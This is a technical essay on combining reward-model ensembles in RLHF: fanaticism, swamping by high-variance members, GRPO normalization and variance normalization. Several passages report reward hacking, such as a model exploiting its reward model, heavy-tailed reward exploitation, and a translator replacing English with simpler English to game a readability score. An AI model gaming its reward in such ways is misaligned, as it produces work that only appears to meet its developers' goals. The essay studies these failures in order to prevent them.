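The weighted mean, or MEC, is Pascalian. The proof constructs a new theory that makes MEC adopt any chosen ranking of the options. Let s be the largest absolute combined score that the existing theories give any option, and let m = 2s + 1. The new theory has credence w and scores the lowest-ranked option m/w, the next 2m/w, and so on. After multiplication by w, these scores add m, 2m and so on to the options' totals. Each step is larger than any difference the existing theories can produce, so the new theory's ranking prevails however small w is. In the medical example, W must score the refusal more than 18 points above the answer with warnings to outweigh U and V. If W's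 weight were 0.001, the gap would have to exceed 1,998 points.

The worst-case rule is Pascalian too, for a simpler reason. It ignores weights, so a theory decides the outcome, however low its credence, if it scores every option lower than the other theories do. A theory whose scores are never the lowest has no effect. If the robot's deontological theory scored the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000, it would still favour the right room, but the utilitarian scores would always be the lowest and the robot would go left.

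Szabo and colleagues adapt the trimmed mean from statistics. For each option, this rule sorts the theories by score and drops the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring ones, up to a total credence of k at each end. It then adds up the remaining scores, weighted by credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that the rule is not fanatical for theories with a total credence of k or less, but is fanatical above that level. With k = 0.1, the robot drops the deontological scores and goes left.

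The weighted median is the score with at most half the weight below it and at most half above it. It isn't k-fanatical for any k below one half, and it also sends the robot left.

The medical example shows how the rules respond to extreme scores in either direction. X is an enthusiast with the same weight as W, 0.1, that scores the full answer (A) at 60, the answer with warnings (B) at 20 and the refusal (C) at 0. The table adds the uncertainty-penalized rule, which Szabo and colleagues do not discuss, with a penalty of half the weighted variance:

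| Rule | U and V only | With W, the pessimist | With X, the enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | A | C | A |
| Worst case | B | C | B |
| Uncertainty-penalized | B | C | C |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | A | A | A |
| Weighted median | A | A | A |

Under the worst-case rule, W decides the outcome and X has no effect. The penalized rule chooses the refusal in both cases, even though U, V and X all rank it last. X's high scores spread the members' scores for A and B so widely that the penalty puts both responses below the refusal. An extreme score can therefore block a response under this rule whether it is high or low.

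### The price of the median and the trimmed mean

In the medical example, U has more than half the weight, so the median is always U's score: 2 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. Even if V also scored the full answer at −60, as W does, the medians would stay the same. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Under the median, Alice would follow the theory she gives 51% credence, which is what maximizing expected choiceworthiness was meant to prevent.

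When no member has a majority, the median can even give a tiny member the deciding vote:

| Member | Weight | Response x | Response y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.48 | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 0.48 | 0 | −1 |
| R | 0.04 | −5 | 5 |
| Weighted median | | 0 | 1 |

P and Q both rank x above y, and without R the median is 5 for x and 0 for y. With R included, y wins under the median, and it would still win if R's weight were one in a million and P and Q shared the rest equally. In this example, x wins under the weighted mean, by 4.6 to 0.2.

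This is consistent with the theorem, because a rule counts as fanatical only if small members can dominate whatever the other members are like. The proof that the median isn't fanatical needs only one case where they can't, and it uses one in which a single theory keeps more than half the credence. R doesn't need extreme scores, only scores outside the range of P's and Q's. So the median limits how much the size of a small member's scores matters, but a small member can still decide the outcome between two large ones.

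A small change in weight can flip the trimmed mean's choice. If W's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.11 at V's expense, the rule with k = 0.1 no longer drops W, and its choice changes from the full answer to the refusal. The rule can also violate unanimity, because it removes whole members and may remove more weight for one response than for another. For example, three members with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 might score x at 10, 9.8 and 11, and y at 9, 9.5 and 10. All three prefer x. For x, the rule drops one small member at each end and keeps 0.8 × 10 = 8. For y, both small members are at the top, where the limit allows the rule to drop only one, so the total is 0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 8.15 and the rule picks y.

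A better version would cut exactly a tenth of the weight from each end, splitting a member's weight where necessary, and average the rest. This version satisfies unanimity, and when W's weight reaches 0.11, it switches to the answer with warnings instead of going straight to the refusal.

In a seed ensemble, an outlier is probably a mistake, so trimming it is sensible. With five equally weighted members, k must be at least 0.2 to drop any of them. Trimming is harder to defend for groups of raters, because a group that makes up a tenth of the population loses its say on the responses it objects to most. Szabo and colleagues favour moderate trimming as a compromise between sensitivity to stakes and to credence.

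### Limiting the scores instead

The proof for the weighted mean relies on scores of any size. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a member of weight w can change the difference between two responses by at most w, so a 1% member can never overturn a lead of more than 0.01. Developers can impose such limits by transforming each member's scores before averaging them. The sigmoid function σ, which turns Bradley-Terry scores into probabilities, is one candidate. Its logarithm is another:

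| Transformation | A (full answer) | B (answer with warnings) | C (refusal) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 | C |
| Sigmoid | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.29 | A |
| Log-sigmoid | −6.28 | −2.28 | −1.25 | C |

The sigmoid stops W from deciding the outcome, but it also turns W's scores of −60 for the full answer and −20 for the answer with warnings into practically zero, so the large difference between them is lost.

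The log-sigmoid can't rise above zero, but it has no lower limit. For very negative scores it nearly equals the score itself, so W's −60 and −20 barely change, while the differences between U's and V's higher scores shrink. This gives W more influence, and the refusal now beats the answer with warnings by about 1.03 instead of 0.2.

Comparisons determine a member's scores only up to an added constant, and the result of any curved transformation also depends on that constant. Adding 30 to all of W's scores changes the sigmoid's choice from A to B. Developers therefore first subtract each member's score for a reference response, but the result then depends on which reference they choose. The full answer wins by 0.52 to 0.50 if the reference is the answer with warnings, while the answer with warnings wins by 0.793 to 0.791 if the reference is the refusal.

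Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of success in which a response is good in some respect if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the scores of the response and the reference. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability that a response is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities. Adding the log-sigmoid scores gives the logarithm of that product, so the sum rewards responses for being good in every respect.

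For example, suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good in each of two respects, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The sums of their raw scores are equal, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response scores much higher when the probabilities are multiplied.

Wang and colleagues tested this with small models and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. As a baseline, they trained on weighted sums of the raw scores and reported the weights that worked best. They used a larger reward model to measure how often a response beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better at every strength of the KL penalty. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores, which is expected if zero means something different on each prompt.

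The plain sigmoid did better than the log-sigmoid in later tests. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter language model with PPO and measured its win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for length. Training on the raw score gave a win rate of 0.1%, because the model had learned to exploit the reward model. The log-sigmoid gave 48%, and the sigmoid of the centred score gave 71%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0%, so not every way of restricting scores works. The sigmoid's advantage was smaller with GRPO. Each test used a single reward model, so the results show that the sigmoid limits exploitation but don't show that it combines ensemble members well.

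Fu and colleagues' method can also average the sigmoid over several reference responses. This gives the average probability that the response beats them, which is a Borda score computed from a reward model. Averaging these scores across all members of an ensemble comes close to the voting rule that pooled training follows in the ideal case.

Limiting scores can also give a low-weight member a new way to decide the outcome. Suppose U has 99% of the weight and scores two responses at 10 and 8, while W has 1% and scores them at 0 and 0.2. After the sigmoid, U's scores differ by only 0.0003 and W's by 0.05, so W wins. This is a harmless tie-break if both responses are excellent by U's standards, but if U's scores run high on every prompt, W will keep winning for no good reason.

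### How extreme real scores are

Most reward models probably don't produce scores extreme enough for a member with very little weight to decide the outcome. In the *Rufus-Air* data, preferred responses scored four to seven points higher than rejected ones on average. If the other members favor one response by five points, a member with a weight of 0.1 must favor the alternative by more than 45 points to change the outcome, and a member with a weight of 0.01 must favor it by more than 495. But we can infer little from averages about the rarest scores, which optimization selects for.

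The effect of extreme scores depends on how quickly they become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If errors in the reward cause the heavy tail, such a policy may be no better than the starting policy.

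Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t², so one response in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand raises the average reward by at least about 1, with a KL divergence of 0.006. A policy that produces scores above a million one time in a million raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.00001. If the probability of exceeding t were instead e^(−t), an exponential tail, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 1.

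Giving this heavy-tailed reward model a low weight in an ensemble provides little protection. If its weight is 0.01, its score has to exceed 100,000 to add 1,000 to the mean. Such responses are ten thousand times rarer than those scoring above 1,000, but producing them one time in a thousand raises the KL divergence only from 0.006 to 0.015. As the threshold rises, the KL divergence needed for the same average gain again shrinks towards zero. In RLHF, fanaticism would appear as the language model finding the rare responses that one low-weight member greatly overrates.

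The median and the worst-case rule rarely let a wildly inflated score decide the outcome if the seeds' errors are independent. Suppose each of five seeds wildly overrates one response in a thousand. At least one seed then overrates about five responses in a thousand, and a single such error is enough to distort the mean. The median fails only when at least three seeds overrate the same response, which happens about once in a hundred million responses, and the worst-case rule fails only when all five do. Neither rule would correct errors that the seeds share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

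The evidence on tails is mostly reassuring for ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with the Starling 7B reward model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found only modest gains. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13.

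Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe commonly used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to a high power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. When they trained a language model on these scores using GRPO with a KL penalty, its training score kept rising, while its score from a stronger reward model rose and later collapsed.

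Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence largely prevented the collapse. The Rényi penalty punishes large increases in a response's probability more severely. Developers can therefore guard against extreme scores through the penalty as well as the aggregation rule. But Zhang and colleagues point to searches that found nonsensical text with abnormally high scores, so a score distribution that looks light-tailed on ordinary prompts may not stay light-tailed under optimization.

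In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the responses that reward models scored in the top eighth were correct less often than the average response. They used 13 reward models and five kinds of task with checkable answers. This happened in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation. With one reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

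Picking the best response depends only on how a reward model ranks the candidates, so applying a sigmoid to a single model's scores would not have helped. It could help an ensemble, because transforming each member's scores before averaging can change the combined ranking. Gui and colleagues explain that a pool of 32 responses can't be used to detect failures that appear only in a longer search. Reinforcement learning may search much further than that.

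Scores alone may not be enough to detect the danger. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail for each prompt and chooses more cautiously when many responses score close to the maximum. This improved results in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and tests of human preference. But Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores did not predict where a long search would do harm, whereas a measure based on correct answers predicted it very well. The two studies used different measures of the tail, but the second suggests that developers need some outside evidence of quality.

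### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives also have serious drawbacks. The problem also arises from uncertainty about facts, when an enormous outcome has a tiny probability. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Beckstead and Thomas argue roughly as follows. Someone with a guaranteed good outcome is offered a prize ten times larger in exchange for reducing the chance of getting it by 1% of its current value. That looks like a good deal, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 700 such deals, the chance of winning is below one in a thousand and the prize is 10^700 times larger than the original.

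Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the deals, however much larger its prize, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes further problems with rejecting fanaticism, including preferences that depend on remote events the choice doesn't affect, and concludes that fanaticism is more plausible.

Bounding the reward amounts to refusing one of the deals. Near the sigmoid's lower limit, W's scores for two responses barely differ, even if one is far more harmful. A developer who accepts the limit will therefore sometimes run a small risk of catastrophe for a modest benefit.

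But these arguments are about gambles with known stakes. A score of −60 from a Bradley-Terry reward model mostly reflects extrapolation, and it is not timid to ignore a number that no evidence supports. The arguments are much stronger for a member whose scores estimate harm on a meaningful scale, such as expected deaths.

A developer may also want a safety model to have a veto, so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a dangerous answer. In that case, a low-weight member that decides the outcome is working as intended. The log-sigmoid sum of Wang and colleagues works as a soft veto, because adding log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the product is close to zero if any one of them is.

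The weighted mean is an unreliable veto. In the medical example, W blocks the full answer only because U scores it at 2. If U scored it at 9, the full answer would win. Optimization selects for high-scoring responses, so the veto is most likely to fail on a dangerous answer whose helpfulness U overrates. After the log-sigmoid, no score from U could make the full answer win, because U's contribution can't rise above zero.

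Developers can also make the veto an explicit rule, for instance by excluding every response that W scores below some threshold and using U and V to choose among the rest. A threshold of −30 excludes only the full answer, and U and V then select the answer with warnings. A threshold of −10 leaves only the refusal. The developer has to decide how much harm is too much, and W's scores need a fixed zero point. If W was trained on comparisons, a reference response can provide that zero point. Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal for harmlessness.

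## Swamping by members whose scores vary most

A threshold can exclude a response that a safety model scores at −60, but a member can also dominate an ensemble without giving extreme scores, if its scores vary more than the other members' do. Suppose two teachers each determine half of a student's grade. One gives marks between 64 and 70, and the other between 40 and 95. The class ranking will follow the second teacher's marks almost exactly, although both teachers have the same weight and neither gave an extreme mark.

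This is swamping. It requires neither a tiny weight nor an extreme score, only a difference in spread that persists from prompt to prompt.

### Where average and total utilitarianism agree

One way to set an exchange rate between average and total utilitarianism is to choose a population size at which making everyone slightly happier has the same value under both theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows how either theory can swamp the other, depending on the size chosen.

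The table gives the value of making each of 8 billion people one point happier:

| Population size at which the theories agree | Value on average utilitarianism | Value on total utilitarianism | Theory that usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 billion | Total |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | Depends on the credences |
| 10^100 | 10^100 | 8 billion | Average |

In the first row, someone who is much more confident in average utilitarianism must still follow total utilitarianism in almost every choice that changes the size of the population. In the last row, the reverse is true. Each theory ranks the options the same way in both rows. Hedden's case showed that even the middle row's exchange rate, which looks fairest, fails if a policy changes the population enough.

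Adding up reward models' scores fixes an exchange rate in the same way.

### Why spread matters in RLHF

Let R be the weighted sum of the members' scores, R = Σ wᵢrᵢ. The exact solution of the RLHF objective, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves to be unique, is

π_β(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(βR(y))

As β rises from zero, the policy moves away from the base model. The probability of each response changes at the rate

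dπ_β(y)/dβ = π_β(y) · (R(y) − E[R])

so responses with an above-average total become more likely. Multiplying both sides by member i's score and summing over all responses gives the rate at which that member's expected score rises:

dE[rᵢ]/dβ = E[rᵢ · (R − E[R])] = Cov(rᵢ, R)

The averages and the covariance are over responses from the current policy. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives the special case of a single reward, where the covariance is that reward's variance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula for the total change, rather than the rate, in any trait of the responses, including traits that no member scores. The trait's expected value changes by the covariance of the trait with exp(βR), divided by the average of exp(βR), both computed under the base model.

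If the members' scores are uncorrelated, Cov(rᵢ, R) equals wᵢσᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of member i's scores. This rate is in the member's own points. Dividing it by σᵢ expresses it in standard deviations, which makes members with different units comparable, and gives wᵢσᵢ. A member's pull on the policy is therefore its weight times its standard deviation. For example:

| Member | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Share of the variance of R |
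|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 36% |
| Second | 0.1 | 6 | 0.60 | 64% |

If both members' scores follow independent bell curves and the members disagree about which of two random responses is better, the second member's choice gets the higher combined score 59% of the time. That figure would be 7% if both members' scores had the same standard deviation.

In the medical example, if the base model produces the three responses equally often, the weighted standard deviations are 0.75 for U, 0.24 for V and 2.49 for W. Because the members' scores are correlated, calculating how training changes each expected score requires the full covariance. At the start of training, W's expected score rises by 42.9 points per unit of β, while those of U and V, which together hold nine tenths of the weight, fall by 1.8 and 0.07. A single prompt doesn't establish swamping, but the same thing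 would happen on every prompt with similar spreads and disagreements.

The spreads also change as the policy changes. By the time β reaches 1, the language model has almost stopped giving the full answer, which W scores at −60. W's weighted standard deviation has by then fallen to 1.12, which is still the largest of the three.

### How GRPO works

Many developers now use GRPO instead of PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. With several rewards, the usual procedure is:

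1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. Score each response with every reward and add up the weighted scores.
3. Subtract the group's average total from each response's total.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the totals. The result is the response's advantage.
5. Adjust the language model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely, while limiting how much a single update can change the probabilities. Many versions also include a KL penalty.

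If a group contains each response from the medical example once, the totals are −4.8 for the full answer, −1.1 for the answer with warnings and −0.9 for the refusal, and the advantages are −1.41, 0.65 and 0.76. Step 4 does not solve the problem of scale, because the scores have already been added together by then. It divides the contributions of U, V and W by the same number, so W still dominates. If W's scores were a twentieth as large, the advantages would be 0.77, 0.65 and −1.41, and training would suppress the refusal instead of the full answer.

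*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for large groups. If the rewards, after any weighting, are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For the two members in the table above, the correlations are 0.6 and 0.8.

Leaving out step 4 doesn't help either, because the members' contributions to the total keep the same proportions. *GDPO* notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant called Dr. GRPO leave it out, mainly so that a question's difficulty doesn't distort the size of the updates.

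Ichihara and colleagues observed swamping when they trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Before training, a Llama model averaged about 0.65 on both, so the rewards appeared to be on similar scales. GRPO raised its readability score to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score to 0.60. In one case, the trained model replaced an English sentence with a simpler English sentence, which contained no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. When the experimenters normalized each reward before summing, this rose to 69%.

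In a similar run with another model, the readability reward always had the larger standard deviation. Two rewards with the same average can therefore differ greatly in influence.

A reward's scores can also vary widely because of noise alone. In a second experiment, a small network chose among 50 actions, each with a fixed hidden value, and received three rewards. The rewards added noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 to the hidden value, and the experimenters also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second. On average, all three rewards ranked the actions in the same order, so they did not conflict. GRPO still learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, because noise in the first outweighed them.

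### CorrGRPO

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines the number that GRPO divides by in step 4. The variance of the total reward is the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances, so one reward with a wide spread can determine most of it. In the paper's example, three rewards score four responses. The first two have a correlation of 0.98, while the third has a correlation of only 0.11 with either. But the third reward's variance is 14.17, which is 91% of the summed variances and covariances (15.55), so the strong correlation between the first two hardly affects the result.

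To fix this, they replace each covariance with the corresponding correlation coefficient, which doesn't depend on scale. In the example, the sum falls from 15.55 to 5.39, and its square root, which GRPO divides by, falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so all four advantages become 1.7 times as large.

This does not stop the third reward from swamping the others within the prompt. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave the total unchanged to preserve the developer's weights. They show that, for any given prompt, their method multiplies the reward-driven part of the update by a positive number, which leaves its direction unchanged.

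CorrGRPO changes how much each prompt counts. GRPO gives the advantages the same standard deviation on every prompt where the totals differ, whereas CorrGRPO makes them larger on prompts where the total varies more. If the third reward varied only a tenth as much on another prompt, with the same correlations, the advantages there would be about a quarter as large as in the example. A reward that varies widely may therefore gain influence over which prompts affect training most.

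The method did improve results in most of the tests:

| Test | GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass all tests, average of four benchmarks, 7B model | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| Fully correct tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 67.6% |
| Successful attacks on an agent (lower is better), Qwen2.5-7B | 13.5% | 6.2% |

The average on the coding benchmarks improved at all four model sizes, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. But because the direction of the update on each prompt stays the same, these gains must come from the size of the updates and the balance between prompts, not from reducing the dominant reward's share. When Hu and colleagues combined their method with GDPO, which already normalizes each reward, the coding average fell from 48.9% to 48.2%.

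### How current recipes set the scales

Many training recipes published in 2025 and 2026 adjust the scales of their rewards before adding them. The simplest adjustment is to put all rewards in the same range. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this when they trained Meituan's language model LongCat-Flash. Their reward model's raw scores covered a wide range, so they rescaled those scores to between 0 and 1, the range of the rewards for correctness and length.

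However, rewards with the same range can still differ in spread. A pass-or-fail reward that half the responses earn has a standard deviation of 0.5. A bell-shaped score rescaled so that six standard deviations fill the range has a standard deviation of 0.17, so the pass-or-fail reward has three times the influence. Bai and colleagues show that plain GRPO in effect weights each reward by its standard deviation. They therefore also normalize each reward within each prompt, with a method that limits the effect of outliers.

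*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) measures each reward's standard deviation once, on about 5% of the training data, and sets its initial weight to one divided by that number. It then doubles the weight of the reward for covering the right topics. This separates putting the rewards on a common scale from deciding which matter most, which developers often do together when they tune weights by hand. But the standard deviations can change during training. For example, once a model has learned to write summaries of the right length, the length reward hardly varies and loses most of its influence.

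Other recipes keep measuring the spread of rewards during training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) rescales three rewards for generated images to the same spread in every batch. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does this only for its two bonus rewards, which it then multiplies by 0.1 and adds to an unscaled main reward. The relative influence of the bonuses therefore depends on the main reward's spread. Each bonus has a tenth of the main reward's influence when the main reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the same influence when that standard deviation is 0.1.

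Several training methods rescale each reward within each group of responses, as GDPO does. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a Bradley-Terry preference score with a checklist that gives 0 or 1, and says that the weights of a plain sum are extremely hard to tune. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while the rescaled combination raised faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for image captions, with rewards for accuracy, completeness and style. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method gave about 2% higher accuracy than GRPO on questions about images.

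The gains are not uniform. When Bai and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on a smaller model, the score for following instructions rose from 76.5 to 78.6, but the score for creative writing fell from 26.1 to 24.0.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, advises developers to log how much each reward contributes to the sum, whatever its weight. It also objects to giving every reward the same spread, because brevity would then count as much as correctness even if correctness should matter more. But this is an objection to equal weights, since a developer can normalize the rewards and then give correctness a larger weight.

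Larger weights may not be enough, though. *GDPO* found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often optimizes for the easy one regardless of the weights. The covariance formula suggests one reason. If a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, the correctness reward is the same for the whole group, so it has no effect at any weight and the other rewards determine the entire update.

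*What Broke & Why* recommends gating, which means giving the secondary rewards only when the main goal is met. In its example, a search agent trained on a plain sum of rewards learned to cite sources and save costs, but its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Bai and colleagues also use a gate. If a response scores below 0.5 on a checklist of requirements, they cap its reward-model score at the checklist score. A gate prevents a secondary reward from compensating for failure on the main one, but the developer must decide which reward is the main one, and this is easier when the rewards are for correctness and brevity than when they represent two groups of people.

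### Swamped or outvoted

A group can lose most conflicts simply because it is small. Suppose an ensemble contains two groups, weighted by their shares of the population, 80% and 20%. If their scores are independent and bell-shaped, the minority wins the following share of conflicts over pairs of responses:

| Spread of the minority's scores compared with the majority's | Conflicts the minority wins |
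|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 4% |
| Equal | 16% |
| Four times as large | 50% |

With equal spreads, the majority outvotes the minority, which is enough to explain why the minority wins only 16% of conflicts. Whether the minority deserves more protection is a question about voting rules. The drop from 16% to 4% is swamping, because the groups' sizes stay the same and only the spread changes. In the last row, the minority swamps the majority and has as much say as a group four times its size. This could happen if the minority's raters agree with one another and the majority's don't, since a reward model learns larger gaps between scores when its raters agree.

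A developer can distinguish swamping from outvoting by rescaling all members' scores to the same spread and seeing which decisions change. The minority in Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment was outvoted rather than swamped. The experiment pooled everyone's comparisons into one reward model, so there were no separate scores to rescale.

### When a wide spread reflects high stakes

Perhaps a member whose scores vary widely should prevail more often. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers the reply that some moral theories have more at stake than others. Its coauthors disagree about whether the aim of giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how much is really at stake on each theory.

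The same reply can apply to groups of people. Suppose one group wants recipes to include allergy warnings because some of its members could die without them, and another finds the warnings tedious. The first group should win even if it is smaller. But the argument has a limit, which philosophers illustrate with the "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that satisfying them always outweighs what everyone else wants. Someone might accept that the monster has more at stake and still think it unfair to let one person decide everything.

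The reply that a wider spread of scores reflects higher stakes fails for a seed ensemble, because all the members estimate the same quality. If one seed's scores have twice the spread of another's, the likely causes are chance and overconfidence.

For groups and objectives, the overall size of the spread is also weak evidence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that multiplying all of a model's rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so a developer has to remove differences in scale before using variance to measure how well a model separates responses. After that, the pattern across prompts may still be informative. A safety model whose scores spread widely on questions about overdoses and narrowly on questions about punctuation is probably responding to a real difference between the questions.

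A developer can also look for signs that the spread is accidental:

- Retraining with a different stopping point or a different penalty on large scores should leave the spread roughly the same. If the spread changes and the rankings don't, it reflects a technical setting.
- Rewording a response without changing its meaning should barely change its score. If the score moves a lot, much of the spread is noise, as it was in the experiment with 50 actions.
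- Asking the same raters to judge the same pairs again shows how consistent they are. If a group's wider spread disappears after correcting for consistency, it is no evidence that the group cares more.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that the stakes are high, because annotators who follow a simple rule in their instructions also produce large and stable gaps. To rule out that explanation, a developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as doctors' estimates of how many people each answer would injure, or raters' reports of what they would give up to avoid that answer.

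## Variance normalization and the aim of equal say

Without outside evidence about the stakes, a developer can aim for equal say, meaning that members of equal weight have equal influence whatever the scale of their scores. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend this aim for moral theories in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They want a rule for moral uncertainty to be neutral between theories such as utilitarianism, contractualism and forms of virtue ethics. If someone is very confident in one theory, the rule should not generally recommend options that are very bad on that theory.

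Methods differ in the statistic they use to measure a member's influence, such as the range or the variance of its scores. Each method rescales every member's scores so that its chosen statistic is the same for all of them.

### The trouble with equal ranges

Range normalization gives every member's worst option a score of 0 and its best option a score of 1. Lockhart's principle of equity does this separately for each decision, and developers do something similar when they map every reward to a value between 0 and 1.

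Range normalization fails for theories that sort options into two classes. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save this person's family. The difference between lying and not lying takes up the absolutist theory's whole range, while saving a family takes up only a minute fraction of the utilitarian theory's range. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that after range normalization the person must not lie, even if their credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

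A safety classifier can have the same effect in an ensemble. Suppose it gives half of all responses a 0 and the other half a 1, while a helpfulness model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a range of 100. If the developer equalizes the ranges, the classifier can overturn a two-point lead in helpfulness with a weight of 2%. If the developer equalizes the standard deviations instead, the classifier needs a weight of more than 50%.

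Two other proposals fail a simpler test, that a theory and its mirror image should have equal influence. Sen mentioned a method that amounts to equalizing the distance between the worst option and the average, and Sepielli suggested equalizing the distance between the best option and the average. Suppose one theory scores nine options at 0 and a tenth at −10, while its mirror image scores nine at 0 and a tenth at +10. The best option is 1 point above the average on the first theory and 9 points above it on the second, so Sepielli's method would give the first theory nine times the influence of the second, and Sen's would give the second nine times the influence of the first.

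Variance normalization passes both tests, but a member can still have extreme influence on rare occasions. If the safety classifier gives a 0 to only one response in 10,000, the gap between its two scores is 100 standard deviations, and a weight of 2% is again enough to overturn the two-point lead.

### Two arguments for variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give two formal arguments. The first treats a member's scores as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. Members that score every option equally have no influence, and their points form a straight line. The distance from a member's point to this line can therefore measure that member's influence.

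In the medical example, U's scores for the three responses are 2, 1 and −1. The nearest point on the line has all three coordinates at 0.67 and is 2.16 away. W's scores are −60, −20 and 0, and its distance from the line is 43.2, exactly twenty times U's. With n options, the distance is always √n times the standard deviation, so members with equal variance are equally far from the line.

This argument assumes the usual straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each coordinate, the statistic to equalize is the average distance from the median. If distance is the largest of those differences, the statistic is the range. Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, but the paper concedes that this advantage is not decisive.

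The second argument starts from voting power, the probability that a vote changes the result when nothing is known about the other votes. Suppose a tiny amount of credence in a theory is added to an unknown mixture of others, and let d be the difference between options A and B on that theory. The chance that the extra credence reverses the order of A and B is proportional to d. Giving every theory the same chance of being decisive therefore means equalizing the average of d over all pairs of options. But some reversals matter more than others. The gain from this one, as measured by the theory, is also d, so the expected gain is proportional to d². Averaged over random pairs of options, d² is twice the variance.

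Variance is the only statistic that both arguments support, which is why the paper tentatively prefers it.

### Three things a normalized score could mean

Rescaling scores is easier than interpreting the result, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three possible interpretations. Normalization could describe how the theories' stakes really compare. It could be the right way to weigh the theories even though their real stakes differ, much as somebody might scale down a utility monster's preferences for the sake of fairness. Or it could supply a common scale for theories whose stakes are not otherwise comparable.

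The first claim is plausible for a seed ensemble, whose members estimate the same quality from the same data, so any difference in their spreads is probably accidental. The second claim makes more sense for groups of raters, because people can reasonably demand equal influence without claiming that they all have the same amount at stake. The third fits objectives such as whether code runs and whether it is easy to read, since it is hard to see what fact would settle how to trade one off against the other.

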